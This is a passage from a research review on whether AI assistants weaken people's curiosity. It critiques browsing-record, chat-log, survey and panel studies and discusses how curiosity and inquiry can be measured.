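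None of these studies measured lasting changes in how curious people are, which is the fourth claim about curiosity, and hardly any counted the further questions people asked unprompted.

| Study | Outcome | Length of exposure | Delay before testing | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More skipping without the assistant in two of three experiments | Under 15 minutes | None | Giving up sooner |
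| Wu and colleagues | Motivation down 11% and boredom up 20% on moving to solo work | One task | None | Weakened curiosity, indirectly |
| Melumad and Yun | Less time spent and less original advice; about one in four opened a source | One topic | None | Acting less on curiosity |
| Bastani and colleagues | Test scores 17% lower with plain GPT-4, unchanged with a hinting tutor | Four 90-minute sessions | Soon after practice | Giving up sooner, indirectly |
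| Abdelghani and colleagues | Children asked better questions; a gain in judging their own knowledge faded | Training with question-prompting software | None, and a later test | Acting on curiosity (favourable) |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Better results on fresh problems; some students frustrated by questioning | Supervised tutoring sessions | Next new problem | Giving up sooner, indirectly (mixed) |
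| Li and colleagues | Exam scores up 0.32 standard deviations; no detectable change in engagement | A full term | Exams during or after the term | Acting on curiosity, weakly (no detectable change) |

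## What browsing records, chat logs and surveys show

In nearly all the experiments with AI assistants, researchers set the task and decided when people could get help. Browsing records and chat logs show what people do when they decide for themselves, often over months, and surveys add how users think they have changed. But researchers did not assign the assistants at random, so the people who use them most may have been different to begin with.

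### More websites after adoption

Comscore, an American measurement company, records the websites that many thousands of US households visit on their computers and gives them rewards such as free software in return. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow 4,394 people who started using an AI assistant between August 2023 and January 2024. They set each person's start date as the first of three consecutive weeks of use.

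Their method is an event study, which here compares people's behaviour in the weeks before and after they adopt. Week 0 is the week of adoption, so it may fall in September for one person and December for another. The researchers compare every other week with the last one before adoption, adjusting for each person's usual level of browsing and for anything that affected everyone that week, such as a holiday. In an invented example, someone visits 30 websites in the week before adopting and 36 four weeks later, while people who haven't adopted go from 28 to 30 over the same dates. The estimated change is 4 websites, the adopter's increase of 6 minus the others' increase of 2.

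In the twelve weeks after adopting AI assistants, people visited more distinct websites than before, even not counting search engines and the assistants. The increase appeared immediately and then shrank. People also briefly searched more.

This would be good news for curiosity if the assistant caused it. But subtracting everyone else's change isolates the assistant's effect only if adopters would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and people often try a new tool because something in their lives has changed. A parent who has just learned that their child has coeliac disease may start asking ChatGPT about gluten and visit twenty new websites about symptoms and recipes in the same week, but they would probably have visited most of those websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues raise this possibility, and the sudden rise and slow fade are roughly what we would expect if people started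 using assistants when their questions got harder.

The definition of adoption probably adds to the rise, because someone who uses an assistant three weeks running must be at their computer in all three, and people aren't always at their computers every week. Gholami and colleagues try to allow for this by including how often each person visited email sites, but that may not be enough. The measure also counts five shops selling toasters the same as five pages on Olbers' paradox, so it doesn't distinguish shopping from curiosity.

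### Inside a browsing session

The same researchers also recruited 308 people who installed software that recorded the pages they saw, including their conversations with assistants. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity. The 187 participants who used assistants averaged 17 websites per session when they used only a search engine, 21 when they used both, and about 6 when they used only an assistant.

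The figure of 6 is weak evidence for Le Cunff's prediction that questions will become endpoints, because these people also visited about 6 websites in sessions where they used neither tool. Their search-only sessions were also longer than their assistant-only sessions, typically lasting almost two hours. When Gholami and colleagues adjusted for session length and compared each person only with themselves, assistant-only sessions covered about half a website fewer than search-only ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

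Adjusting for session length may or may not be right, depending on why the sessions were short. If people use only an assistant when they have one small thing to do, their sessions should be compared with equally short searches. But if sessions were short because the assistant gave a good answer, the shortness is part of the effect, and adjusting for length hides it. We can't tell from the records which explanation is correct.

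When people used both tools in a session and switched from one to the other without going back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the assistant. Yet people opened another website within five minutes of 70% of their queries to an assistant, compared with 64% of their searches. Only about a quarter of Melumad and Yun's participants opened a source, but the percentages here include visits to any outside website, even ones unrelated to the question.

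### Fewer searches after five months

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a different result over a longer period. The study also used Comscore's records, for 2,041 households that adopted an assistant in roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. Because people who never adopt may differ from those who do, the researchers compared adopters only with households that would adopt later.

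In the first three weeks, households that had averaged 33 searches a week made 18 more than expected. Padilla and colleagues attribute this spike largely to the three-week definition of adoption, which supports the suspicion that Gholami's result has a similar cause. They found no clear change over the next four months. From week 20, households made about 7 fewer searches a week than expected. Gholami's study covered only twelve weeks, so it could not have detected a decline that began this late.

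| Weekly activity | Average before adoption | Change from week 20 | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −22% | −43% to −1% |
| Searches with a question word | 3.8 | −33% | −58% to −9% |
| Searches for a website's name alone | 0.8 | −30%* | −69% to +9% |
| Visits to websites from search results | 21.7 | 0%* | −50% to +49% |
| Page requests to the smallest websites | 1,154 | −42% | −78% to −6% |
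| Distinct education websites | 1.3 | −40% | −66% to −15% |

\* Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Padilla and colleagues say that people searched less for answers but just as much for websites they already knew by name. That contrast looks weak, because the best estimates in the table are almost the same for both kinds of search, though the second is less certain.

A fall in question searches doesn't mean people had fewer questions. Comscore recorded visits to assistants but not what people typed there, so a household that made seven fewer searches could have asked ChatGPT three or thirty questions instead. The estimated number of visits from search results hardly changed, perhaps because the missing searches were mostly of a kind where people rarely clicked a result. But the estimate is so imprecise that these visits could have fallen by half.

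The results for small and educational websites are more worrying for anyone who, like Le Cunff, values accidental discoveries. The smallest websites, about 4.5 million of them, together receive a quarter of all traffic, so they are where readers are most likely to find something they had never heard of. The assistants of 2023 rarely offered links that could have led people there. But education websites include the systems that universities use to set and collect coursework, so a student who visits fewer of them may just have finished a course.

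That possibility also matters for Padilla and colleagues' main argument against self-selection, which is that any other cause would have had to leave people's searching unchanged for about five months and then reduce it. A university course could do that if a student started using ChatGPT soon after the course began and searched less once the course ended. The comparison with later adopters accounts for this only if their courses ran on the same timetable.

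Reading Wikipedia is probably the closest thing in these records to idle curiosity. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in it, but their data are compatible with anything from a fall of 88% to a rise of 72%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that human visits to Wikipedia's pages fell by about 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation blamed on AI and social media.

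### Searches that end without a click

In the first four months of 2026, 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024, according to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). The figure was already about 45% ten years ago, so the trend began long before AI assistants.

Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* (2026) explains that clicks on ordinary links, advertisements, Google Maps and YouTube all count as clicks, but another Google search doesn't. So if someone reads in a summary why Venus is hot, and then searches for whether the same could happen on Earth, the first search is counted as having no click.

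Searches that people followed with another search account for most of the increase in searches without a click. Their share rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. If none of them led to a click, the share of searches after which people simply stopped rose by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on which of SparkToro's 2024 figures is used. SparkToro's data don't distinguish follow-up questions from rewordings, and neither do Google's own figures on rising use.

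Even these figures are rough. SparkToro used data from different companies in the two years. It also assumed that two-thirds of searches happen on phones, and treated a phone search as finished after ten seconds of inactivity. Someone who spent fifteen seconds reading a summary on a phone before opening a link may therefore have been counted as not clicking.

Pew Research Center has better evidence on the effect of AI summaries. It tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people clicked an ordinary link on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They ended the session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary, and it may favour questions that a paragraph can answer. Still, the difference is large, and the summaries probably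 contributed to it.

But a click is partly an effort people make to get an answer, like the key presses in Liquin's experiments. When Google shows the answer on its own page, people no longer have to make that effort, so clicks would fall even if everyone wanted answers as much as before. And someone who stops after a good answer may ask another question an hour later in a different app.

In Gholami and colleagues' records, search sessions in which Google showed at least one AI summary covered 17 websites on average, compared with 12 for other search sessions. The gap shrank to about two websites after they adjusted for session length and differences between people. People may use the time a summary saves to look at other things. But a session with more searches has more chances to include a summary, so the gap might exist even if summaries had no effect.

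### Where the saved time goes

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used Comscore's browsing records of over 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024 to study what people do with the time that assistants save. To separate the effect of adopting an assistant from the changes in need that lead people to adopt one, they scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021 was on websites that do things ChatGPT can also do. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so the score can't reflect a need that arose at the moment of adoption. They used the score as an instrument, meaning they looked only at the part of adoption that it predicted.

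Adopting ChatGPT barely changed how much time households spent on productive tasks such as education, job hunting and research, including time on ChatGPT itself. Time on search engines and news sites fell, and leisure browsing rose. Households therefore don't seem to have spent more time looking into things, but they may have looked into more of them. Blank and colleagues estimate from a model that ChatGPT made productive tasks about twice as efficient. If so, the same hours would cover about twice as much. Some of the leisure browsing may also have been driven by curiosity, since astronomy videos could be classed as entertainment.

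The estimated rise in leisure browsing, to more than four times as much, is suspiciously large. The way an instrument works helps explain why. Households that scored one standard deviation higher in 2021 were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. To estimate the effect of adoption, the researchers essentially divide the difference in leisure browsing between such households by 0.025, which multiplies it by 40. A difference of about 4% is therefore enough to produce the whole result. Families whose children were still studying online in 2021 would have had high scores, and their leisure browsing could easily have grown a few per cent more than other people's once schools returned to normal. Blank and colleagues control for each household's broad mix of browsing in 2021, but a bias this small would be hard to rule out. The records also leave out phones.

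### What people type into ChatGPT

Browsing records can't show what people wanted to know. In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025, held through public web pages run by the Allen Institute. They trained software to judge whether a search engine could have handled each input, and the answer was no for 79% of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that assistants let people inquire in new ways.

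Many of those inputs weren't inquiries, though. The group leaned heavily towards requests for fiction, images, role-play and editing, and a request to rewrite an email isn't a question that Google couldn't answer. The software also apparently required 90% confidence to label an input searchable, so doubtful cases would have made the unsearchable group larger.

Gholami and colleagues' smaller sample is more informative on this point. About two-thirds of the conversations were requests for information. Of those requests, roughly 60% were for an explanation, 24% for a summary and only 4% for a simple fact. Mishra and Henriksen feared that assistants would mostly feed deprivation curiosity. The low share of requests for simple facts is evidence against that, although a student who needs an explanation for tomorrow's seminar may only want to be rid of the question.

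Yu and colleagues also argue that the inputs a search engine couldn't handle covered a wider range of subjects. They used software to place each input in an abstract space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance from the centre of each group to its farthest point was 1.083 for the inputs a search engine couldn't handle and 1.042 for the rest.

A maximum tends to grow with the size of the group, and one group here was nearly four times the size of the other. In the same way, the tallest person in a city of four million will usually be taller than the tallest in a city of one million, even if the average height is the same. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 95th percentile, the distance that 95% of inputs fall within, which depends much less on group size. The value was 1.0329 for both groups. They describe this as a similar result, but unless one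 of the numbers is a misprint, this measure shows no difference between the groups.

Within long conversations, people's inputs became 4.6% less varied between the first turn and the 70th. When Yu and colleagues read a random selection, they noticed that follow-up questions stayed close to what ChatGPT had just said. That could be a sign of narrowing, but inputs should also become less varied when someone pursues a subject in depth, for example by asking why Venus is hot, then how its atmosphere got so thick, then whether Earth's could do the same. People who continue for 70 turns may also be doing something unusual, such as acting out a long story.

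Yu and colleagues suggest that more varied answers could widen people's questions. When a reply was one standard deviation more varied, the user's next input was 0.5% more varied. This difference is tiny, and the data can't show that the reply caused it.

Chat logs contain the follow-up questions that trivia experiments leave out, so researchers could use them to estimate k, the average number of follow-ups per question. They would have to separate real follow-ups from rewordings and orders such as "make it shorter". They would also need to know how many follow-ups the same people asked before they had an assistant. Yu and colleagues point out that no public dataset even allows a comparison with other people who used search engines during the same period.

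### What users say about themselves

When asked directly, most students say AI has helped their motivation. For *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025. About 65% said AI had made them more motivated to learn actively, 22% noticed almost no change and 13% said they were less motivated. Students were more divided about independent thinking, which 56% thought had improved and 26% thought had declined.

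These are students' guesses about how motivated they would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Almost all of them (96%) also said AI had made their learning more efficient, and finishing work faster may well make students feel motivated regardless of any change in their interest in the subject. The study also relied partly on convenience sampling.

Fan and Liu got the most favourable answers from students who said they had used generative AI for more than three years, and they suggest that the benefits may build up over time. But ChatGPT had been out for only 26 months when they ran the survey, so anyone who reported three years' use either was a very early enthusiast or had misremembered. The group would also exclude students who tried AI and gave it up because it bored them.

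*Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Zeineb Farhat conducted in-depth interviews with 45 people in France, aged 18 to 25, who used ChatGPT every day. Some said that quick answers had made them less motivated to learn new things, and that learning felt less rewarding without the struggle. One student had stopped taking notes and said, "now I just ask ChatGPT whenever I need something". Others used it to get past writer's block or do tedious work, and felt more confident as a result.

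The interviews show how a loss of interest might come about, and the students' accounts are close to what self-determination theory and learned industriousness would predict. But the interviews can't show how common that loss is, because forty-five daily users are a small group. People who have read that ChatGPT makes users lazy may also use that idea to explain an ordinary lack of enthusiasm, and Farhat spoke to each student only once.

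*Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* (Yin, Jin and Yang, 2026) comes closer to tracking change. It surveyed 788 students at a Chinese university in four rounds between January and December 2025, with different students each time. Scores for creativity when working with AI were lower than January's in every later round, and by December the difference was 0.55 points on a five-point scale (d = −0.95). Dependence on AI and intrinsic motivation to use it showed no reliable change.

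A d of −0.95 is a very large drop for eleven months, but it may not be a drop in creativity. Students answered questions about whether they felt AI helped them think of more ideas and see problems from several sides. In interviews, 20 students recalled being excited about AI at first, then disappointed by misleading answers, then more careful. If most students went through this, their scores would fall because they thought less of the AI. The mix of students also differed between rounds. The first round included no science students, and 69% of students in the last were in their first year. Adjusting for such differences changed the result little, but students in different rounds showed signs of using the rating scale differently, so Yin and colleagues treat the comparison with caution.

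The stable intrinsic motivation score is mildly reassuring, but it measured students' interest in using AI and in the work they did with it. A student could stay interested in those while losing interest in everything else.

### How self-selection could produce either result

Surveys can find a strong association between curiosity and using an assistant, in either direction, even if assistants have no effect on curiosity, so the association alone doesn't show what effect they have. Suppose half of a class of 100 students are curious, and 40 of those 50 use an assistant because they like trying things, compared with 20 of the other 50. Then 67% of users are curious, but only 25% of non-users. In another class, the students who use an assistant are mainly those who want to get homework over with, so 20 of the 50 curious students use one, compared with 40 of the other 50. Then 33% of users are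 curious, compared with 75% of non-users.

*How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a large survey of Mexican high school students, found that students with different kinds of motivation used AI differently, and that the pattern differed between mathematics and writing.

*Too much ChatGPT?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study of 326 business students in Pakistan by Sundas Azeem and Muhammad Abbas. Students who used AI more for their coursework had less belief in their ability to succeed (self-efficacy), felt more helpless and had slightly lower grades. But conscientious students used AI less, and they tend to do well with or without it. Openness to experience, the personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, had no significant link with how much students used AI. This is slight evidence that curious people use AI assistants about as much as others do.

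Azeem and Abbas surveyed the students three times, measuring personality first, then AI use, then self-efficacy, helplessness and grades. Because they measured helplessness only once, at the end, they can't tell whether students became helpless after using AI or used AI because they already felt helpless. They measured grades as a student's average over the whole degree so far, which partly reflects work done before the AI use they asked about.

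Shao and Wang (2026) report the opposite for self-efficacy in *Generative AI an academic equalizer*. They had 200 science and engineering students in China write part of a scientific paper, either with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI assistant, or with ordinary support. Afterwards, the students who had used DeepSeek reported more intrinsic motivation and more confidence in their scientific writing, especially those with weaker academic records. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the researchers assigned students to the two conditions, although the study wasn't a fully randomised experiment.

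The two findings may not conflict, since someone could easily feel more capable with an assistant and less capable without one. Students who have just written something good with DeepSeek may be rating what they can do with its help. Azeem and Abbas asked how capable students felt of succeeding in their studies generally, which includes exams they have to sit alone.

Self-reports of AI use can distort results too. Blank and colleagues cite research suggesting that people underreport their use because they worry about how it looks. If keen students are the most embarrassed about using AI, some keen heavy users will be counted as light users, and AI will seem worse for motivation than it is. The bias will run the other way if struggling students are the most embarrassed.

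### Following the same people

A panel study can avoid some of these problems because it measures the same people repeatedly and compares each person with their own past. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* reports a panel study of design students over 14 days of teaching. Students who used AI more were on average more confident in their design learning, with a moderate correlation of 0.32. The links from one day to the next were much weaker. A rise of one standard deviation in a student's AI use, relative to their usual level, predicted a rise of 0.043 standard deviations in confidence the next day. The same rise in confidence predicted a rise of 0.059 standard deviations in AI use the next day.

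The daily figures suggest that most of the 0.32 correlation between AI use and confidence reflects lasting differences between students, or something else that affects both. A survey taken on a single day would have found only the correlation, which a reader might have taken as evidence that AI builds confidence. The daily effects were small and positive, contrary to the worry that using AI undermines confidence. They could still add up over a year if they didn't fade, but 14 days are too few to tell.

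*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) covers a much longer period. In August 2025, its researchers resurveyed people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024, to see whether their reasons for using AI, measured a year earlier, predicted which of them would develop problematic use. The second survey also covered loneliness, dependence on AI and how people used it.

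None of these panels measured curiosity. As late as April 2026, Desvaux and colleagues listed the lack of controlled studies of how language models affect curious behaviour as the most urgent gap in the field. The August 2025 survey took a median of 19 minutes, and the ten statements that Whatley and colleagues used to measure trait curiosity would have added a minute or two. Including them in both years would have filled part of that gap by letting the researchers check whether the heaviest users had become less curious than everyone else.

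## How curiosity and inquiry can be measured

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how curious people are and behavioural tests to measure how they act on that curiosity. Most of these instruments predate the widespread use of AI assistants, and some give misleading results when researchers compare people who have an assistant with people who don't.

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. Internal consistency, reported as alpha or omega, approaches 1 when people's answers to the items on a questionnaire agree closely. Retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, matters more in a study of change.

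### Questionnaires

On the psychologist Jordan Litman's epistemic curiosity scale, people rate how often ten statements apply to them. Five statements measure curiosity as interest and five measure curiosity as deprivation. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) used items such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas" for interest and "I often find myself thinking about unresolved questions" for deprivation. In Whatley and colleagues' sample, the ten statements had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.82. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a Chinese translation on 723 people and found similar consistency within each set of five. But the statements fitted Litman's two categories poorly until the researchers dropped two statements.

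The scale's main weakness is that its deprivation half may not predict how much people want to learn a missing fact. Among Hirsch and colleagues' 160 participants, people with higher interest scores were more curious about trivia questions (a correlation of 0.27), but deprivation scores didn't reliably predict that curiosity (−0.09). So if assistants raised people's deprivation scores, as Mishra and Henriksen might expect, those people wouldn't necessarily want quick facts more than before.

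Todd Kashdan and colleagues' revised Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale has 24 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Despite its name, it gives six scores: joyous exploration, deprivation sensitivity, stress tolerance, thrill seeking, and open and covert curiosity about other people. One joyous exploration item is "I find it fascinating to learn new information." *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)* (Grüning and Lechner, 2022) reports omega reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.92 in a British sample of 483. Retest correlations over about two weeks were lower, from 0.64 to 0.76.

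The joyous exploration scale had a reliability of 0.72, so a person's score typically moves by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between two sittings, even if the person hasn't changed. Researchers can therefore use the scale to track the average of several hundred people, but not to determine whether ChatGPT has made a particular user less curious.

Joyous exploration also correlated at about 0.5 with how competent people felt with digital technology. People who feel more competent probably take up AI assistants sooner, so users could have scored higher on joyous exploration than non-users before they ever used one.

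Adding the six scores together would be a mistake. If assistants lowered exploration scores and raised deprivation scores, the total might not change. The review *Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity* found that 13% of articles treated curiosity as having several dimensions but then analysed a single global score.

The Need for Cognition scale measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking, with items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Its developers, Cacioppo and Petty, kept the statements that best separated university teachers from assembly line workers. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) reports internal consistency (alpha) of 0.80 to 0.90 for the longer versions and offers a six-item one. It also describes a two-item version that missed an effect the longer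 versions reliably detect.

The scale is well suited to testing the worry that people will stop wanting to think for themselves. But it measures curiosity poorly, because someone can badly want to know why the night sky is dark and still be happy not to have to work it out.

In the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, people who have just done a task rate their agreement with statements such as "I enjoyed doing this activity very much". *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles* calls the inventory's interest items a "self-report proxy" for intrinsic motivation. These items are usually consistent with one another, but some of the inventory's other items aren't. In a study of virtual-reality cycling, *Effect of affective feedback and competitiveness on performance and the psychological experience*, alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.91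 for interest and only 0.66 for the sense of having a choice, which is one of the main things to watch in self-determination theory. People also judge a task against whatever they did before it, so the boredom that Wu and colleagues found after ChatGPT use is hard to interpret.

Researchers mostly measure state curiosity by having people rate trivia questions. The ratings in Whatley and colleagues' study had a reliability of 0.988, far higher than that of any of the questionnaires. Some of that consistency may come from people who rate every question an 8, and a person's habits with rating scales don't measure curiosity.

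### When an item changes its meaning

For one deprivation item on Kashdan's scale, people rate whether they can spend "hours on a single problem" because they can't rest until they know the answer. Someone who now gets the answer from an assistant in a minute no longer spends those hours, and may give a lower rating while wanting to know as much as ever. An older curiosity scale, described in *Social Curiosity and Gossip*, includes the statement "I like to ask someone how it works" about seeing a complicated machine. A person who photographs the machine and asks ChatGPT has to decide whether that counts as asking "someone".

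Even a little drift could be mistaken for a real effect. If assistant users rated the "hours" item one point lower and answered the other three deprivation items as before, their average would fall by 0.25. In *Capturing, clarifying, and consolidating the curiosity-creativity connection*, Koutstaal, Kedrick and Gonzalez-Brito (2022) report a standard deviation of 1.30 for deprivation among American students. The drift would therefore produce a d of 0.19, about the size of effect that researchers studying assistants might hope to find.

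Statisticians can detect this kind of drift by testing for measurement invariance, that is, whether different groups respond to the items in the same way. If users and non-users with the same overall deprivation answer the "hours" item differently, its meaning has probably changed. Kashdan's scale passed such tests, at least partly, across age, sex, education and two countries, but the data came from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. The tests also can't detect a drift that affects every item equally, so researchers should ask some participants what they were thinking of when they answered.

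Parents' reports of their children's curiosity could also become less accurate. *Uncertain world* used a scale on which parents rate statements such as "My child has fun learning about new topics or subjects". A parent whose child asks a tablet questions may hear fewer of them and conclude that the child has stopped wondering.

Researchers could remove the ambiguity by writing new items that mention assistants. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) did this for critical thinking in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, with 13 items on things like checking what an assistant says. People who scored higher also judged a chatbot's claims more accurately. But people who have never used an assistant can't sensibly answer such items, so researchers couldn't use a curiosity scale of this kind to compare users with non-users.

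### Waiting, hints, free time and skipping

In willingness-to-wait tests like Marvin and Shohamy's, people are more willing to wait for an answer when they are more curious, and *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* found the same with questions about COVID-19. In that study, however, the importance people placed on the information and their confidence in the answer together predicted their choices best. Willingness to wait measures how much someone values an answer, which depends only partly on curiosity.

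Offering people information they can't use partly separates curiosity from practical reasons for wanting to know. In *Curiosity or savouring*, people saw a vase of marbles worth different sums of money and decided whether to wait to see the outcome, though knowing it had no practical use. In *Real or bogus*, people could pay to learn the number of the lottery that had already determined their earnings, and 55% paid something.

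Metcalfe and colleagues devised a test in which people choose between a hint and the full answer. This choice comes closer to measuring whether people want to find out for themselves. In two of the three experiments, students clearly remembered an answer better if they had taken hints, which suggests they had been working on it. It is still unknown whether the test ranks people consistently, as a study of individual change would require.

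The free-choice measure is the time people voluntarily spend on a task. Deci used it with puzzles, and his students could read magazines instead. Today the alternative is a phone. If experimenters let people keep their phones, hardly anyone may touch the puzzle, but if they take the phones away, people may do the puzzle to pass the time. Either rule is defensible as long as it is the same for both groups, though heavy phone users may find it harder to go without their phones.

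Whether people skip a problem depends on their ability as well as their persistence, and Liu and colleagues' three-problem test was too short to distinguish between most people. A longer series of puzzles that neither group had practised would work better, especially if the researchers also recorded how long each person tried before giving up.

### Counting the questions people think of

In Koutstaal and colleagues' Curiosity Q&A Task, people read six short factual statements and type any questions that occur to them. One statement is that manufacturers use cochineal in make-up and have also used it to dye other products. Two raters then separate questions about what the statement left out ("What is cochineal?") from other questions on the topic ("Is it dangerous?"), and score how novel each question is. Afterwards, people can click on up to nine ready-made questions to see the answers.

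For each statement, the 179 participants, mostly young women, typed about 0.9 questions about the missing information and 1.6 other questions. The raters agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. People who scored higher on the questionnaire's joyous exploration scale asked slightly more novel questions (a correlation of 0.19) but didn't reliably open more answers, so questionnaires and question counts are evidently not interchangeable.

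People who are quick with ideas have an advantage in the typing stage. Those who could list more unusual uses for a cardboard box or a ruler also typed more questions on the topic (a correlation of 0.34). The questions aren't truly unprompted either, because participants are given an empty text box to fill. Researchers could get closer to everyday curiosity by showing people round an exhibition and noting what they ask, but they would collect far fewer questions. The typing stage is still well suited to comparing AI users with non-users, because asking a question takes everyone the same effort.

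### Paths through Wikipedia

In *Seizing an opportunity*, the philosopher Perry Zurn and the neuroscientist Dani Bassett describe searching centuries of Western writing for ideas of what a curious person is like. They found three: the busybody, who collects unconnected bits of information; the hunter, who follows one line of inquiry; and the dancer, who takes leaps of imagination. They then described each as a network of knowledge.

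Researchers can draw such a network from someone's reading. Each Wikipedia article is a point, and a line joins two articles if their texts are similar. Suppose one person reads about Venus, the atmosphere of Venus, the greenhouse effect and carbon dioxide. If all six pairs of these articles are similar, the network has a density of 1. Another person reads about Venus, Mercury, *Casablanca* and Humphrey Bogart. Only two of the six pairs are similar, so the density is 0.33. The first person looks like a hunter and the second more like a busybody.

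Lydon-Staley and colleagues recorded people's browsing in this way. According to Seiler and Dan, the browsing fell into two types: jumping between very different articles and staying among related ones. Zhou, Lydon-Staley, Bassett and others (2024), cited in *Feeling Wistful* (2026), later studied readers of Wikipedia's mobile app around the world.

A loose network is hard to interpret. Zurn and Bassett treat the busybody as curious, while Seiler and Dan attribute the same jumping between topics to boredom. If assistant users' paths became looser, researchers could therefore report either a new style of curiosity or a loss of it. Asking people how bored they were as they browsed would help distinguish the two.

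Assistants also replace some of the page visits used to build these networks. Someone who would have read three Wikipedia articles about Venus may get all they need from one reply and open Wikipedia only for *Casablanca*. Their network then looks scattered, even though they learned the same things. To avoid this, researchers would have to give assistant users and non-users the same Wikipedia session, with no assistant available.

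### Follow-ups and repairs in chat logs

Chat logs record what people ask assistants, but people often send a second message because the first answer was bad. Researchers can classify a message as a repair if a correct, clear and complete answer to the original question would have made it unnecessary. In a follow-up, the user builds on the answer and asks for something the original question didn't cover.

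| What someone types after asking why Venus is hotter than Mercury | How to count it |
|---|---|
| How did its atmosphere get so thick? | Follow-up |
| Could that happen to Earth? | Follow-up |
| I meant at night | Repair |
| Say that without the jargon | Repair |
| But Mercury is closer to the Sun | Unclear: it may be a complaint or a real puzzle |
| Cut that to 100 words | Instruction |
| Now do number 4 on the worksheet | New task |

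Counting repairs and instructions as follow-ups can change the result. Suppose that 100 questions in a log lead to 60 further messages, of which 25 are repairs, 15 are instructions and 20 are follow-ups. Counting all 60 messages gives a value of 0.6 for k, the average number of follow-ups per question. The correct value is 0.2, the point below which instant answering produced less inquiry than slow search in the earlier calculation.

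Automatic measures can miss whether a message follows up the previous answer or repairs it. The variety score that Yu and colleagues used, for example, depends on how far a message lies from the centre of all the messages in its group. Human raters should be better at telling follow-ups from repairs, though preferably they wouldn't know whose messages they are reading.

Even perfect coding wouldn't reveal motives, since a student may ask about the atmosphere of Venus only because it will be in the exam. A change in k from one year to the next may also come from the software, because a better model needs fewer repairs, a wordier one answers the next question before the user asks it, and suggested questions can produce a follow-up from someone who had none in mind.

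### The equal-cost test

When answers take less effort to get, people seek more of them even if they are no more curious. This problem, identified in *More time and effort, same curiosity*, affects all counts of everyday questions, searches or pages.

Researchers can address this problem by giving people who have and haven't used assistants the same task, requiring the same effort, with no assistant available to anyone. Extending the earlier example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each person thinks of ten questions and pursues those whose answers are worth at least the effort. Suppose a year of using an assistant has made its users 20% less curious, so they value every answer 20% less.

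| | People who search | People with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the ten answers are worth | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 … 8 |
| Everyday effort per question | 6 | 1 |
| Questions pursued in everyday life | 5 | 9 |
| Effort per question in the equal-cost test | 6 | 6 |
| Questions pursued in the test | 5 | 3 |

The assistant users look 80% more inquiring when judged by their everyday questions. When both groups must give up the same number of points per question, the assistant users pursue 40% fewer questions, which correctly shows that they are less inquiring. The test needs to charge enough points to affect how many questions people pursue. At 1 point each, one group would pursue ten questions and the other nine, and a real study could easily miss so small a gap.

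A difference in the test still has more than one explanation. Suppose the users are as curious as ever but have become so used to quick answers that effort feels 25% worse. An effort level of 6 then feels like 7.5, and they again pursue only three questions. Testing other effort levels wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because making answers worth 20% less has exactly the same effect on choices as making effort feel 25% worse.

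Curiosity ratings can distinguish weaker curiosity from a weaker tendency to act on it. If users rate the questions lower, their curiosity has weakened. If they rate them just as high but pursue fewer, they are acting less on their curiosity. Researchers should collect the ratings before telling participants that they can skip. In one of Liquin's experiments, people who were free to skip gave lower ratings than people who weren't, perhaps because those who had decided to skip then reported less interest. Her next experiment didn't repeat this result.

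Two other differences between people can distort tests that measure curiosity by what someone will do to get an answer. Someone who hasn't used a library catalogue or an ordinary search page for a year will be slower with it, so the task should need no skill, such as waiting or pressing a key a set number of times. And a person with ChatGPT on their phone has little reason to wait 25 seconds for the name of a snake when they can look it up on the way home. The best questions for the test are therefore ones that no assistant can answer, such as which lottery decided the participants' pay or how a toy built for the experiment works.

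In the table below, "direct" means that an instrument measures what the claim is about, and "partial" means that other things strongly affect the result. The last column assumes that researchers repeat the measure over months.

| Instrument | People feel less curious | People act less on their curiosity | People give up sooner without an assistant | People's lasting disposition changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
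| Curiosity ratings before an answer | Direct | No | No | Partial |
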